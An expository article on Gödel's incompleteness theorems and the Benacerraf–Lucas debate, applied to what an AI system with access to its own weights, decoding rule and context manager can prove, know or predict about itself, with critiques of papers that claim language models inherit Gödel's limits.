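# What an AI system can know about itself from its own weights: the limits set by Gödel's theorems

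## Formal systems, Gödel's theorems and model weights

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are two results in mathematical logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. They limit what a formal system can prove, and the second concerns what such a system can prove about itself. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1960s over what the theorems imply for human minds. The theorems seem to apply more directly to artificial intelligence, because an AI system runs as a program, and theorems about formal proof translate into theorems about programs. An AI system could also, in principle, read its own parameters exactly, which no person can do with a brain. What it could then prove, know or predict about itself depends partly on logic from the 1930s and partly on facts about neural networks.

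### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting statements, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and the last statement is the theorem. A computer must be able to check whether something is a proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, this means a mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether any given statement is an axiom and whether any given step applies a rule correctly.

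*Gödel for Goldilocks* (2014) gives a toy example of a formal system. Axiom 1 is "for any integer x, x + 1 > x", and Axiom 2 is "for any integers x and y, x + y is an integer". The only rule is transitivity, which says that if x > y and y > z, then x > z. If we add a rule for substituting a particular integer for a variable, we can prove that (x + 1) + 1 > x. By Axiom 2, x + 1 is an integer, so Axiom 1 gives (x + 1) + 1 > x + 1. Axiom 1 also gives x + 1 > x, and transitivity combines the two. A computer can check each step without understanding what ">" means.

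In 1931 Gödel had no general definition of a mechanical procedure. Alan Turing supplied one a few years later with the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. *Consequences of a Goedel's misjudgment* (2015) quotes a 1963 footnote in which Gödel said Turing's work had provided "a precise and unquestionably adequate definition" of a formal system. Gödel concluded from this that both theorems hold for every consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of number theory.

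The standard example of such a system is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms cover zero, the step from a number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Some systems are too weak for the theorems to apply. In arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, for instance, every statement in the system's language can be proved or disproved.

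A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system is always consistent, since a statement and its negation are never both true, but a consistent system can be unsound. For example, a system whose only axiom is "2 + 2 = 5" and which has no rules is consistent, because it never proves the negation of its axiom, but it is unsound because the axiom is false. An inconsistent system with ordinary logic proves every statement in its language, because anything follows from a contradiction. Claiming that a system with ordinary logic is consistent therefore amounts to claiming that it never proves 0 = 1.

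### Statements as numbers

The theorems depend on arithmetic, which is about numbers, being able to express facts about proofs. Gödel made this possible by giving every statement a number. One way to do this is to assign a number to each symbol, then use the symbol numbers, in order, as exponents of successive primes. Three symbols numbered 5, 2 and 7 become 2⁵ × 3² × 5⁷ = 22,500,000, and factorising that number recovers the symbols. Any scheme works so long as a machine can convert in both directions. Logicians write ⌜A⌝ for the number of the statement A. A proof is a list of statements, so it gets a number too.

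Let T be a formal system that contains some arithmetic. "The list numbered x is a proof in T of the statement numbered y" is a relation between two numbers that a computer can check. Even very modest systems of arithmetic contain a formula for any relation of this kind and prove the right answer in each particular case. The provability predicate, Prov_T(y), is the formula "there is a number x such that x is the number of a proof in T of the statement numbered y". If T proves A, then T also proves Prov_T(⌜A⌝), because the number of that proof is such an x. When T does not prove A, however, T may be unable to prove that it doesn't. The arithmetic statement that T is consistent, Con(T), is short for "not Prov_T(⌜0 = 1⌝)".

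The last ingredient is the diagonal lemma. For any property of numbers A(x) that the language can express, there is a sentence D such that T proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

The sentence D is true exactly if its own number has property A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* proves this using only substitution. A formula with one variable has a gap, and a machine can fill the gap with any number, including the formula's own. Let B(x) be the formula "property A holds of the number of the sentence that results from putting x into the gap of formula number x", and let k be the number of B(x). Putting k into the gap of B(x) gives the sentence D, which is true exactly if A holds of the number of the sentence that results from putting k into the gap of formula number k. Formula number k is B(x), so that sentence is D itself. Each of these steps is a computation,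 so T can prove the equivalence.

The lemma guarantees only that D and A(⌜D⌝) have the same truth value, provably in T, and not that they have the same meaning. The encyclopedia therefore advises caution about the common gloss that D "says of itself" that it has property A.

### The two theorems

Apply the lemma to the property "T does not prove the statement with this number". The result is a sentence G, the Gödel sentence of T, for which T proves

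G ↔ not Prov_T(⌜G⌝).

Suppose T proves G. Then T also proves Prov_T(⌜G⌝), since a proof exists and T can check it. But from G and the equivalence, T proves ¬Prov_T(⌜G⌝), so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G, and G is true because it holds exactly if T has no proof of it.

To prove the negation of G, T would have to prove that some number codes a proof of G. If T is consistent, no number does, and T can prove this for each particular number. T would then prove that such a number exists while also ruling out every candidate. This is not a direct contradiction, so consistency alone does not exclude it. Excluding it requires a slightly stronger assumption, 1-consistency, which means that whenever T proves that a number with some mechanically checkable property exists, one really does. Under that assumption T proves neither G nor its negation, so T is incomplete. In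 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a more elaborate sentence for which consistency is enough. The modern form of the first incompleteness theorem is therefore that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some statement of its own language undecided.

G is unprovable in T, but if we add G to T as a new axiom, the larger system proves it in one line, so the theorem does not produce a truth that nobody can prove. The larger system has a Gödel sentence of its own.

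The second incompleteness theorem is that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency. The first half of the argument above ("if T is consistent, T does not prove G") is itself reasoning about numbers, which T can carry out, so T proves "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which a consistent T does not. Writing the argument out inside T takes considerable work, and the formula Con(T) must express consistency in the natural way. If Con(T) is defined with Rosser's modified notion of proof instead, T can prove it, but the result is of little use.

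The theorem rules out only a proof of Con(T) in T itself. A stronger system can often prove Con(T), and mathematicians may have conclusive grounds for believing it.

The second theorem also yields a better example of a system that is consistent but unsound. Let U be the system formed by adding to PA the axiom "not Con(PA)", which denies PA's consistency. If PA is consistent, this axiom is false, but U is still consistent. If the axiom led to a contradiction, PA could prove Con(PA) by reductio, which the second theorem rules out. Solovay (2004), in *PA is consistent*, gave this example on a logicians' mailing list in answer to whether a consistent theory can prove a falsehood. Raatikainen (2006), in *extensions of PA that prove "false" statements*, also derived it from the second theorem.

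U also proves a false statement about itself. U includes all of PA, so any contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in U, and U can prove this. U therefore proves that it is inconsistent, although it is consistent. According to a post from Oxford University Press (2016) on a theory built the same way, adding the true statement that the theory is consistent makes it inconsistent, while adding the false statement that it is inconsistent leaves it consistent.

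U also shows the error in a common argument. Grigoryan's lecture notes for AI readers, *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* (2026), argue that if a system proved the negation of G, then G would be false, hence provable, and the system would be inconsistent. This assumes that the system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, and not just that it is consistent. U is consistent, yet it proves the negation of its own Gödel sentence. Similarly, a system's reports on its own reliability can be consistent and still be false.

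### Machines and their outputs

Formal systems and theorem-proving machines are equivalent. *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (Benacerraf 2003, first published in 1967) explains this equivalence, then uses it against the claim that minds cannot be machines. Given any formal system, we can build a machine that goes through all finite texts in order of length, checks whether each one is a proof, and prints the last line of each proof. The machine eventually prints every theorem and nothing else. Conversely, given any machine that prints statements, we can define a "proof" of a statement as the step-by-step record of the machine's run up to the moment it prints that statement. A computer can check such a record. *A Simple Character String Proof of the "True but Unprovable" Version* (2014) directly defines a proof system as a Turing machine that reads a string of characters and either halts on it or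 does not.

Logicians call a set that a machine can list in this way recursively enumerable. Being able to list a set doesn't guarantee being able to decide what belongs to it. The listing machine eventually prints every theorem of PA, but if a statement is not a theorem, the machine runs forever without establishing that it isn't. No machine can determine for every statement whether it is a theorem of PA.

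Programs are texts, so they can be numbered as statements are. W_e is the set of statements that machine number e prints, and is empty by convention if e is not the number of any program. Benacerraf stresses that one can mechanically recover the whole program from e, and much of the later argument depends on this. Such a number is called a code of the machine. Given e, constructing Con(W_e) and the Gödel sentence is routine. Other descriptions pick out a set of statements without supplying a code. For example, "everything the device in the next room will ever print" may describe the same set as W_e, but someone who has only this description and a view of the outputs cannot write down the Gödel sentence. The same set can also have many codes, since different programs can print the same things.

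Every machine yields a set W_e, but Gödel's theorems apply to that set only if it is consistent, contains enough arithmetic and includes what follows logically from its members. They do not apply, for example, to a machine that only prints "2 + 2 = 4" for ever.

### What a model's weights are

A language model is a neural network, not a machine that prints theorems. The network is a long calculation that alternates multiplications and additions with a few simple fixed functions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and a large model has many billions of them. Together with the architecture, which is the plan of the calculation, they determine what the network computes. Training runs over huge amounts of text and adjusts the weights little by little so that the network gives higher probability to the word that actually came next. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use.

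To produce text, software cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network processes these lists layer by layer and ends with a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, often by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of errors in language models, describes each token as depending on the preceding ones through a conditional probability. The file of weights contains nothing that looks like an axiom or a rule of inference.

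The same survey nevertheless treats language models as complex formal systems and concludes from the second theorem that logical inconsistencies in their output are unavoidable. This does not follow, because under the theorem a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, but it need not contradict itself. The theorem applies to PA, for example, which is consistent as far as anyone knows. It is also unclear which of a model's outputs should count as its theorems, since it may affirm a statement in one conversation and deny it in the next. The logical results bear on an AI system once someone has specified which statements they are meant to cover, such as those the system would put forward as proved.

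Benacerraf concluded that a person may be a machine without being able to find out which one. An AI system with weight access, the ability to read its own parameters exactly, as a file or through tools, may know which machine it is. This raises the question of what such a system can prove, know and predict about itself. Gödel's second theorem limits what it can prove, and Löb's theorem (1955) extends the limit from consistency to general trust in its own proofs. Knowledge adds the requirement that whatever the system knows must be true. Prediction is a more practical problem, because a system may have all of its weights and still have to work out what they will make it do.

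## Benacerraf's argument that a machine cannot ascertain its own program

Benacerraf was answering the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas, who claimed in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that Gödel's theorems refute mechanism, the view that a mind is a kind of machine. A machine that produces statements corresponds to a formal system. If it is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which it cannot produce as true. Lucas argued that a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true, so the person is not that machine. He described this as a game in which the mechanist first names any machine as a model of Lucas's mind, and Lucas replies with that machine's Gödel sentence. If the mechanist adds the sentence to the machine as an axiom, he has a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even if he adds a rule that generates Gödel sentences forever,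 the enlarged machine still follows a definite rule and so has a Gödel sentence of its own.

Gödel's theorem gives Lucas only the conditional "if this machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true", and the machine can prove that too. Lucas does better than the machine only if he can also establish that it is consistent. Benacerraf pointed this out, then tried to build the best version of Lucas's argument, assuming that whatever Lucas can prove is true.

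### The derivation

Benacerraf writes the derivation in the first person, but the "I" can be any reasoner, human or artificial. Let S be the set of statements that the reasoner can prove, given as much time as it needs. A proof here need not belong to any particular formal system, but it must show conclusively that the statement is true, so S contains nothing false. Some deductions are too long or complicated for the reasoner to follow, so S may not contain all the logical consequences of its members. Benacerraf therefore also defines S*, the set of all logical consequences of S.

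Every statement in S is true, and logic derives only truths from truths, so every statement in S* is true and S* is consistent. The reasoner can produce this proof, so the statement "S* is consistent" belongs to S, and hence to S*. This does not conflict with the second incompleteness theorem, which applies only to formal systems, because the argument has not yet assumed that S* is the output of a machine.

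Every subset of a consistent set is consistent, and the reasoner can prove that as well. S* therefore contains the statement that, for every machine number x, if W_x (the set of statements that machine x prints) is a subset of S*, then W_x is consistent.

Now suppose that for some machine number e three things hold:

- (a) S* contains the statement "W_e contains basic arithmetic".
- (b) S* contains the statement "W_e lies within S*".
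- (c) S* does in fact lie within W_e.

Part (c) is the mechanist's claim, in the form Lucas denies, that some machine can prove everything the reasoner can. For basic arithmetic, Benacerraf uses Q, a very weak system with a few axioms about addition and multiplication and no induction. The contradiction then follows in five steps.

1. By (b) and the general statement about machines, S* contains "W_e is consistent". The word "consistent" has its ordinary meaning here.
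2. The second theorem is about a particular formula of arithmetic, Con(W_e), which has the machine's program coded into it. The reasoner can prove that for any machine whose output contains basic arithmetic, the formula is true exactly if the output is consistent in the ordinary sense. By (a), the reasoner can prove that W_e is such an output, so S* contains Con(W_e).
3. By (c), everything in S* is in W_e, so W_e contains Con(W_e).
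4. By the second theorem, W_e is inconsistent.
5. The reasoner can prove that W_e lies within S*, and it proves only truths, so W_e does lie within S*. S* is then inconsistent too, although the reasoner has proved that it is consistent.

### Why the machine needs a name that reveals its program

Lucas would reject (c) and conclude that no machine can match him. But the contradiction shows only that (a), (b) and (c) are not all true of the same machine. The reasoner could still be a machine and be unable to prove (a) or (b) about that machine. Benacerraf thought (a) was the less likely to be false. He concluded that "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one".

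The statement "W_e lies within S*" can be true even if the reasoner cannot prove it. The reasoner may be able to prove each statement that machine e prints and still have no proof of the general claim that it can prove them all.

The way the reasoner identifies the machine also matters. Suppose it identifies the machine only as "the machine that prints exactly what follows from what I can prove". The claim that the machine's output lies within S* is then trivial, and the reasoner can prove that the output is consistent in the ordinary sense. But it cannot take step 2, because the description does not include the machine's code. The reasoner can therefore prove its own consistency, stated in words, without conflicting with Gödel's theorems.

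Watching a machine's output would not help much in finding its program. Fano and Graziani (2011), in *Gödel and the fundamental incompleteness of human self-knowledge*, point out that no finite set of theorems, however large, determines a single algorithm that produces them. Benacerraf thought that if the machine is oneself, there may be no way to find the program at all.

### A paradox in the premises, and its repair

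Benacerraf was not sure that his derivation was sound, and explained why in an appendix. By diagonalisation, there is a sentence D that is true exactly if D is not in S, the set of sentences the reasoner can prove. Everything in S is true, so if D were in S, it would be true, and therefore not in S. Hence D is not in S. But this argument proves D, so D is in S. The contradiction uses only the principle that whatever the reasoner can prove is true, and the assumption that the reasoner may use this principle in its own proofs. It does not depend on the reasoner being a machine or on any incompleteness theorem. Benacerraf left the repair to another paper.

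*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) describes how the logician William Reinhardt avoided the paradox in the 1980s. He treated "the reasoner can prove that" as an operator, a symbol placed in front of a statement, rather than as a property of the statement's number. The paradoxical sentence then cannot be written, because the diagonal lemma works on properties of numbers. Under the operator's strong axioms, the reasoner can prove every law of logic, and can prove B whenever it can prove both A and "if A then B". It proves only truths, and whenever it can prove a statement, it can prove that it can do so. It can also prove each of these axioms.

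No real reasoner knows every law of logic, since most of them contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner grants the strong axioms to help Lucas's case, because the more the reasoner can do, the easier it should be to show that it outdoes every machine.

Reinhardt proved that there is no machine number e for which an idealised reasoner can prove that it is machine e. He also proved that one can add the claim that the reasoner is some machine without producing a contradiction. In 2000 Timothy Carlson proved that one can consistently add that the reasoner *knows* it is some machine. So even in a setting free of Benacerraf's paradox, an idealised reasoner may know that it is a machine but can't know which one, as he suggested.

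### A system that has its own code

No person has a listing of their own program, but an AI system might have one if its weights and the software around them amount to a program in the required sense, which is not obvious. Suppose a system has a code e and assumes that e is its own, so that S is the set W_e.

All three parts of Benacerraf's assumption now hold. From e the system can write a second program that prints everything that follows logically from what program e prints. The output of this second program is S*, so (c) is true. The system can prove (b) because it knows how it constructed the second program. It can prove (a) by running that program until it has printed the few axioms of Q, since the program also prints whatever follows from them. The contradiction therefore follows unless we give up something else.

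We cannot conclude that the system is not a machine, because we started with its program. The remaining premises to question are that the system proves only truths and that it can prove this about itself.

Suppose everything the system proves is true, but it has no proof of this. Take the program that lists the theorems of PA, for example. PA can describe that program and prove that it prints the axioms of Q. As far as anyone knows, everything the program prints is true. But PA does not prove its own consistency, so the statement that leads to the contradiction is not in S*. The logician Samuel Alexander has described a similar machine for knowledge, which knows its own code but doesn't know that everything it knows is true.

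Suppose instead that the system asserts, of the program it has in hand, that everything the program proves is true. It can then derive the program's consistency in the arithmetical form, so by the second theorem the program is inconsistent. We can write such a program deliberately, because there is a standard way to make a program contain a copy of its own code. The program starts from the axioms of PA plus the statement "this very program never proves a contradiction", and lists what follows. If PA is sound, adding Con(PA) to it introduces no contradiction. But the statement added here also applies to the system that includes it, so the program proves its own consistency. It therefore proves a contradiction, and with it every other statement in its language.

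Much like most people, a system can also be wrong about some things and not claim to be right about everything.

According to Koellner, Gödel told the logician Hao Wang that if some theorem-proving computer is equivalent to human mathematical intuition, then either we do not know its exact specification or we do not know that it works correctly. Benacerraf took the first possibility to hold for human beings. A system that has its own code does know its specification, so if it works correctly, it cannot prove that it does.

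Lucas anticipated that somebody might build a very complicated system that answered the Gödel question correctly, and said that it would then no longer count as a machine. This remark helps little here, because a system whose program we hold, and whose behaviour follows from the operation of its parts, is a machine in his sense. If it produced a supposed proof of its own Gödel sentence, it would be sensible to look for the mistake.

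### Other instances of the same program

Benacerraf noticed that his result is stronger than "I cannot know which machine I am". The derivation uses the fact that S* lies within W_e, but the reasoner never has to know this. So a reasoner given a listing of its own program, with no indication of whose it is, still cannot prove both that the program's output contains basic arithmetic and that this output lies within what the reasoner can prove.

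AI developers commonly run many instances of a model from one file of weights. Suppose one instance, A, reads the program of another, B, from a mislabelled file and mistakes B for another company's product. If A's general confidence in its own proofs counted as proof, and A could also prove that it can prove all of B's theorems, then A could prove B's consistency. But B's program is also A's program, so both would be inconsistent, even though A doesn't know that the program is its own.

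The point is even simpler if the program makes no claims about its own soundness. Con(W_e) is a single sentence of arithmetic, so if all instances of program e can prove the same things and one of them can't prove Con(W_e), none of them can. A second instance therefore can't prove to a developer that the first will never contradict itself, but it can still check any particular proof that the first writes out.

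This assumes that the instances can all prove the same things, which is not always true in practice. Two instances of a language model have the same weights but work on different text. If somebody gives B an additional axiom, or a tool that can prove more, B together with the addition is a different machine. B may then be able to prove that A is consistent, though not that B with the addition is consistent.

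One person to whom Benacerraf explained the result concluded that, if we are machines, there are things we cannot know about ourselves or about any others "with the same output as ourselves". Benacerraf did not take sides, and the conclusion needs a qualification. Suppose we modify the program that lists PA's theorems so that, before printing any statement, it checks whether it has already printed the negation and, if so, stops for good. If PA is consistent, the check never stops the program, and the two versions print exactly the same statements. PA can prove that the modified program never contradicts itself, because the check prevents it from doing so, but PA cannot prove that the check never stops the program. The second theorem applies only if the system can prove that the program prints everything that follows from its own output, and PA cannot prove this about the modified program.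 We learn very little about PA from such a proof of consistency. Lucas had already discussed a machine with a similar rule for suppressing contradictions, and dismissed it as irrational because it would accept a form of argument on one occasion and refuse it on another.

### Lucas's rejoinder

Lucas (2003), in *Satan stultified*, first published in 1968, replied that his argument was a method for refuting any specific version of mechanism, not, as Benacerraf had taken it, a proof from neutral premises that minds are not machines. The method requires the mechanist to specify a machine, and Benacerraf's mechanist escapes only by refusing to do so. Lucas thought this position was too empty to hold, and that mechanism should worry us only if someone could, at least in principle, know the program and predict our actions from it.

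That complaint is fair against a mechanist who claims only that some program fits. It doesn't apply to AI systems, because the developer can hand over the program file. If Lucas then produces the program's Gödel sentence, he has found a sentence the system cannot prove, but nobody had claimed that it could.

Lucas also accused Benacerraf's mechanist of omega-inconsistency, which means asserting that some number has a property while being able to show of each particular number that it does not. The mechanist asserts that some number e is the number of Lucas's program. Lucas says that for any particular e, he can check whether W_e contains arithmetic and lies within what he can prove. If it does, he will know it, and the contradiction follows, so he can rule out every candidate.

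The weak point in Lucas's argument is the claim that he can always check whether a machine is consistent. Koellner gives the example of a machine that lists everything that follows from PA together with the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about the prime numbers. That machine is consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true, so Lucas would have to settle the hypothesis to find out whether the machine is consistent. No machine can settle such questions for every machine, so Lucas can't assume that he can in an argument that he is not a machine. Carlson's theorem also gives reason to doubt the claim. The reasoner in his construction knows that it is some machine, and it can never rule out that machine's number, because it knows only truths.

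Lucas could also get the premise he needed from his opponent. Anyone who claims that a formal system T is equivalent to Lucas must concede that T is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves every statement and Lucas does not assert every statement. Lucas can then assert T's Gödel sentence, which T cannot prove. But he is now relying on a premise that his opponent gave him, and T can also derive the sentence if given that premise.

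Lucas wrote in his 1961 paper that a machine cannot take information about itself into account without becoming a different machine, the old one with a new part. He saw this as a defect that conscious minds do not share. Whether or not he was right about minds, his description fits an AI system quite well. Suppose a developer tells a system that reasons from fixed axioms, "Here is your code, and it is consistent." If the system adopts the second claim as an axiom, the code no longer describes everything the system can prove, and the developer's assurance does not cover the enlarged system.

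Lucas eventually fell back on the claim that we *decide* to be consistent. He said that we withdraw one side of a contradiction when we find it, and that belief in our own rationality is an act of faith without which we could not think. This is a reasonable description of how people behave, but it does not prove that we are consistent, and a programmer could give a machine the same policy. Lucas had already accepted that a fallible machine that corrects its errors would still be subject to Gödel's results.

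### Proof and evidence

None of this prevents a reasoner from having good evidence about which program it is. Gödel made a related point in a 1951 lecture, which Fano and Graziani quote. He said that a finite rule might produce everything the human mind can prove. We could then see that its statements are true one after another, but we could never know with mathematical certainty that all of them are. This "could at most be known with empirical certainty", by induction from enough instances. Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, puts Benacerraf's result similarly. If a suitably idealised version of him is a particular Turing machine, he cannot prove that he is that machine, but he may have very good inductive evidence for it.

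Gödel was discussing whether a program's output is correct, and Shapiro which program one is. An AI system could have evidence on both questions. Its developer can supply a file and say that it is the one in use, a log can record which file the server loaded, and the system can run the file on test inputs and compare the results with its own earlier answers. Even a system with full access to its code has to accept "this is my code" on evidence of this kind, because no theorem about numbers establishes which file a particular server loaded. A long record of proofs accepted by independent checkers is evidence that the system's next proof will also be correct.

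Suppose a system has strong evidence that it is program e and that program e proves only truths. It can infer with high confidence that W_e is consistent. But if it prints Con(W_e) as a theorem, the contradiction returns, because W_e then contains its own consistency statement and is inconsistent. So the system has to keep this conclusion separate from the statements it presents as proved. Benacerraf made this point with an imaginary machine called Maud. Gödel's theorems don't prevent Maud from becoming convinced that its Gödel sentence is true, as long as it does not mistake this conviction for a proof.

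Lucas objected that a machine's proofs and its other convictions all come from one program, so its whole output corresponds to some formal system, and Gödel's theorem applies again. The output does come from one program, but the theorem also requires a set of statements that includes everything its members imply, and convictions based on evidence do not form such a set. For example, a system can be 99 per cent confident of each of a thousand independent statements and rightly almost certain that at least one of them is false. The objection does apply to a system that uses every strong conviction as a premise in its proofs.

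## Whether a model's weights are its program

Benacerraf's derivation needs a code from which someone can recover the whole program. For an AI system, the obvious candidate is the file of weights, but that file is only a list of numbers. A server needs other software to run it, and different software can turn the same file into systems that behave differently.

### What the code has to include

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, describe a running language model as a triple (T, D, C). T is the trained network, meaning its weights and architecture. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and reads a window of at most N tokens at a time. D is the decoding rule, which picks the next token from the probabilities that T computes. C is the context manager, the software that selects the tokens that go into the window at each step. When a conversation outgrows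 the window, C may replace the older part with a summary, drop it, or save it to a file. After each new token, C updates its record and refills the window, until some condition ends the loop.

A code for the system has to include all three. If we change D from "take the most probable token" to a weighted random draw, the same weights produce different text. The system is still a definite program if the random numbers come from a fixed seed, because the seed determines every draw. If they come from outside, the code determines only the probabilities. Rounding in the inference code can also matter, since two servers that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different probabilities and occasionally a different token.

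The text in the context window is part program and part input. Many developers put standing instructions at the start of every conversation, and it makes sense to count those as program and the user's question as input. But the line is a matter of convention, because given any program and input, we can mechanically write a second program with that input built in. One file of weights therefore belongs to many programs, including one for each set of standing instructions.

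An agent is a system in which a model repeatedly calls tools, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. Its program also includes its tools' code and the notes it starts with, while web pages and users' replies are input. Cui and colleagues point out that if C can run Python programs, the whole system can carry out any computation, whatever T is. So even if the weights make up nearly all of the program by size, we may learn little from them about what the system can compute.

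### Finite networks and unlimited memory

A network with a fixed window has finitely many possible inputs. Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, puts the vocabularies of current models at between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, there are 10^5,000,000 ways to fill the window. With a deterministic decoding rule, the network is equivalent to a table that lists the next token for each possible window.

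Incompleteness does not prevent anyone from proving facts about a finite table. For example, the claim that the network never answers "yes" when the window ends with a certain question covers finitely many cases. If it is true, PA can prove it by going through them all, although the proof would be too long for anyone to write out. Whether the system will ever stop can be settled in the same way if the decoding rule is deterministic and the record cannot grow without limit, because the system must then either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself for ever. The halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops) is undecidable only for machines whose memory can grow without limit, so its undecidability does not support the argument in *Loki's Dance of Illusions* that language models cannot determine in advance when to stop generating.

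Many texts say that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, cites a 2021 proof. Cui and colleagues object that such proofs usually let the window or the numerical precision grow with the length of the input, so the result concerns a family of ever larger models rather than the single model that is deployed. They show that a fixed network has only a constant amount of working memory, however long the input, if its context manager summarises. If the context manager instead adds each new token at the end of the record and drops one from the front, memory grows in proportion to the input. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that transformers of fixed size and precision with a window of length s can solve the same problems as a Turing machine with memory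 of order s, provided the window is at least as long as the input.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that a single fixed-precision network cannot do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, even if its context window grows. In a sum such as 1 + 1 + 1 + …, every extra term changes the answer. But with rounding, the numbers that mark each token's position eventually repeat, and the attention weight on a single token can become so small that it rounds to zero. Even with infinite precision, the effect of changing one token shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer, so the network cannot keep giving different answers by any fixed margin. However, for every Turing machine, they construct an agent that computes the same thing, using finite-precision transformers, a memory and simple tools.

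A real agent has finite memory, as does a laptop. We still reason about laptops as if they were Turing machines, because the limit seldom affects what a program does and we can add another disk. This idealisation seems reasonable for an agent with external storage, but it is a poor one for a network that has to answer from a single context window.

Gödel's theorems can still apply when a network asserts only finitely many statements under some rule. Suppose these statements include enough arithmetic, which a short list of axioms can supply. If the statements are consistent, the formal system that takes them as axioms has a Gödel sentence. The limit applies to an ideal reasoner with unlimited time who draws every consequence of what the network asserts, whereas the network itself draws only a few.

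### Claims that language models inherit Gödel's limits

Applying Gödel's theorems to an AI system requires first settling which statements the system asserts. Several papers skip this step. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) argues that language models compute only computable functions and therefore share the incompleteness of formal systems. But a pocket calculator also computes only computable functions, and Gödel's theorems do not apply to it.

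*Loki's Dance of Illusions* uses the first theorem to explain factual errors. The survey argues that powerful formal systems cannot be both complete and consistent, so a model will always generate some statements that nobody can verify. But incompleteness means that a system leaves some statements unproved, which is not a factual error. The survey also describes models that contradict themselves within one answer. In its example, a model asked about Joe Biden's achievements as president credits him with a tariff policy from Donald Trump's term. If a system with ordinary logic contained a contradiction, it would prove every statement and so be complete.

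The problem is worse if we count everything a model *could* print as an assertion. A weighted random draw gives almost every token some chance of being picked, unless the software excludes the unlikely ones, so the model's assertions would include nearly every statement along with its negation.

Buono goes furthest in trying to supply the missing step. He turns the table of windows into a formal system whose rules have the form "this text may become the same text plus this token". He argues that the system is consistent within a single run because the decoding rule determines the output uniquely. This argument confuses determinism with consistency, since a deterministic machine can print "P" and later print "not P". Buono concedes that a model may contradict itself from one prompt to another, and that practical models probably don't meet the theorem's other condition because they may be unable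 to compute with a numbering of their own rules.

He therefore turns to a model combined with a parser or a proof checker, a program that verifies formal proofs. He argues that the combination is consistent if both parts are and the interface between them adds no contradiction. These conditions aren't enough, because two consistent systems can contradict each other. For example, if PA is sound, PA plus Con(PA) and PA plus "not Con(PA)" are each consistent, but combining them produces a contradiction.

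Other authors assume what is missing. Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, supposes that a system's reasoning component is a consistent theory with enough arithmetic, whose axioms a machine can list. Such a theory leaves some sentence undecided, but he does not show that any actual model contains one. He also infers that the system as a whole cannot solve that sentence, because the sentences its theory decides are among the tasks it solves. This does not follow, since the system might solve a sentence its theory leaves undecided, for instance by using a stronger theory. It would follow only if the system had no other means of settling sentences. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, makes the same assumption about an agent's reasoning, and describes his remarks on language models as illustrative. By contrast, *On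 the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) presents Gödel's theorems as a historical analogy and states that its results are not corollaries of them.

A developer can supply the missing step with a proof checker. Suppose a model writes proofs, and a statement counts as asserted only when a checker for PA accepts a proof of it. Everything the system asserts is then a theorem of PA, whatever its weights are, and if PA is consistent the system will never assert Con(PA). Better weights may help the model find proofs faster, but they can't remove this limit. We can establish this by reading the checker, which may be a short program, without looking at the weights.

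Without a checker, we could say that a model asserts a statement if it answers "yes" to a fixed question about it, with nothing else in the context window and no randomness. This rule picks out a definite set of statements, but the set may be inconsistent, and the model may answer differently once a user adds a premise.

### How a program can obtain its own code

It may seem that a program could never contain its own complete code, since it would have to be longer than itself. Quines show that this is wrong. A quine is a program that prints its own source text. Here is one in English:

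Write the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the instruction itself, quotation marks included. The method uses one piece of text twice, once as something to follow and once as something to copy. In the late 1940s John von Neumann designed a self-reproducing machine that works the same way. The machine carries a blueprint of itself. One part follows the blueprint to build a new machine, and another copies the blueprint without interpreting it and attaches the copy to the new machine.

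The general result is Kleene's second recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Let f be any computable procedure that takes the number of a program and always returns the number of some program. Then there is a program e that behaves exactly as program f(e) does. The proof is short:

1. For any program u, let d(u) be the program that first runs u with the number u as its input, treats the result as the number of another program, and runs that program on whatever input d(u) received. Writing down d(u) is mechanical.
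2. Let v be the program that takes a number u and returns f(d(u)).
3. Let e be d(v). By step 1, e runs v on the number v. The result is f(d(v)), which is f(e), so e behaves as f(e) does.

If f(x) is "the program that prints x", then e is a quine. But f(x) can also be a program that does anything else with x, such as count its symbols or search it for errors. So for any task a program might perform on its own code, there is a program that performs it and obtains the code by calculation, without opening a file. Access to one's own code is therefore always logically possible. However, the theorem does not give this access to programs that already exist, and a network that learned to predict text need not contain any such construction.

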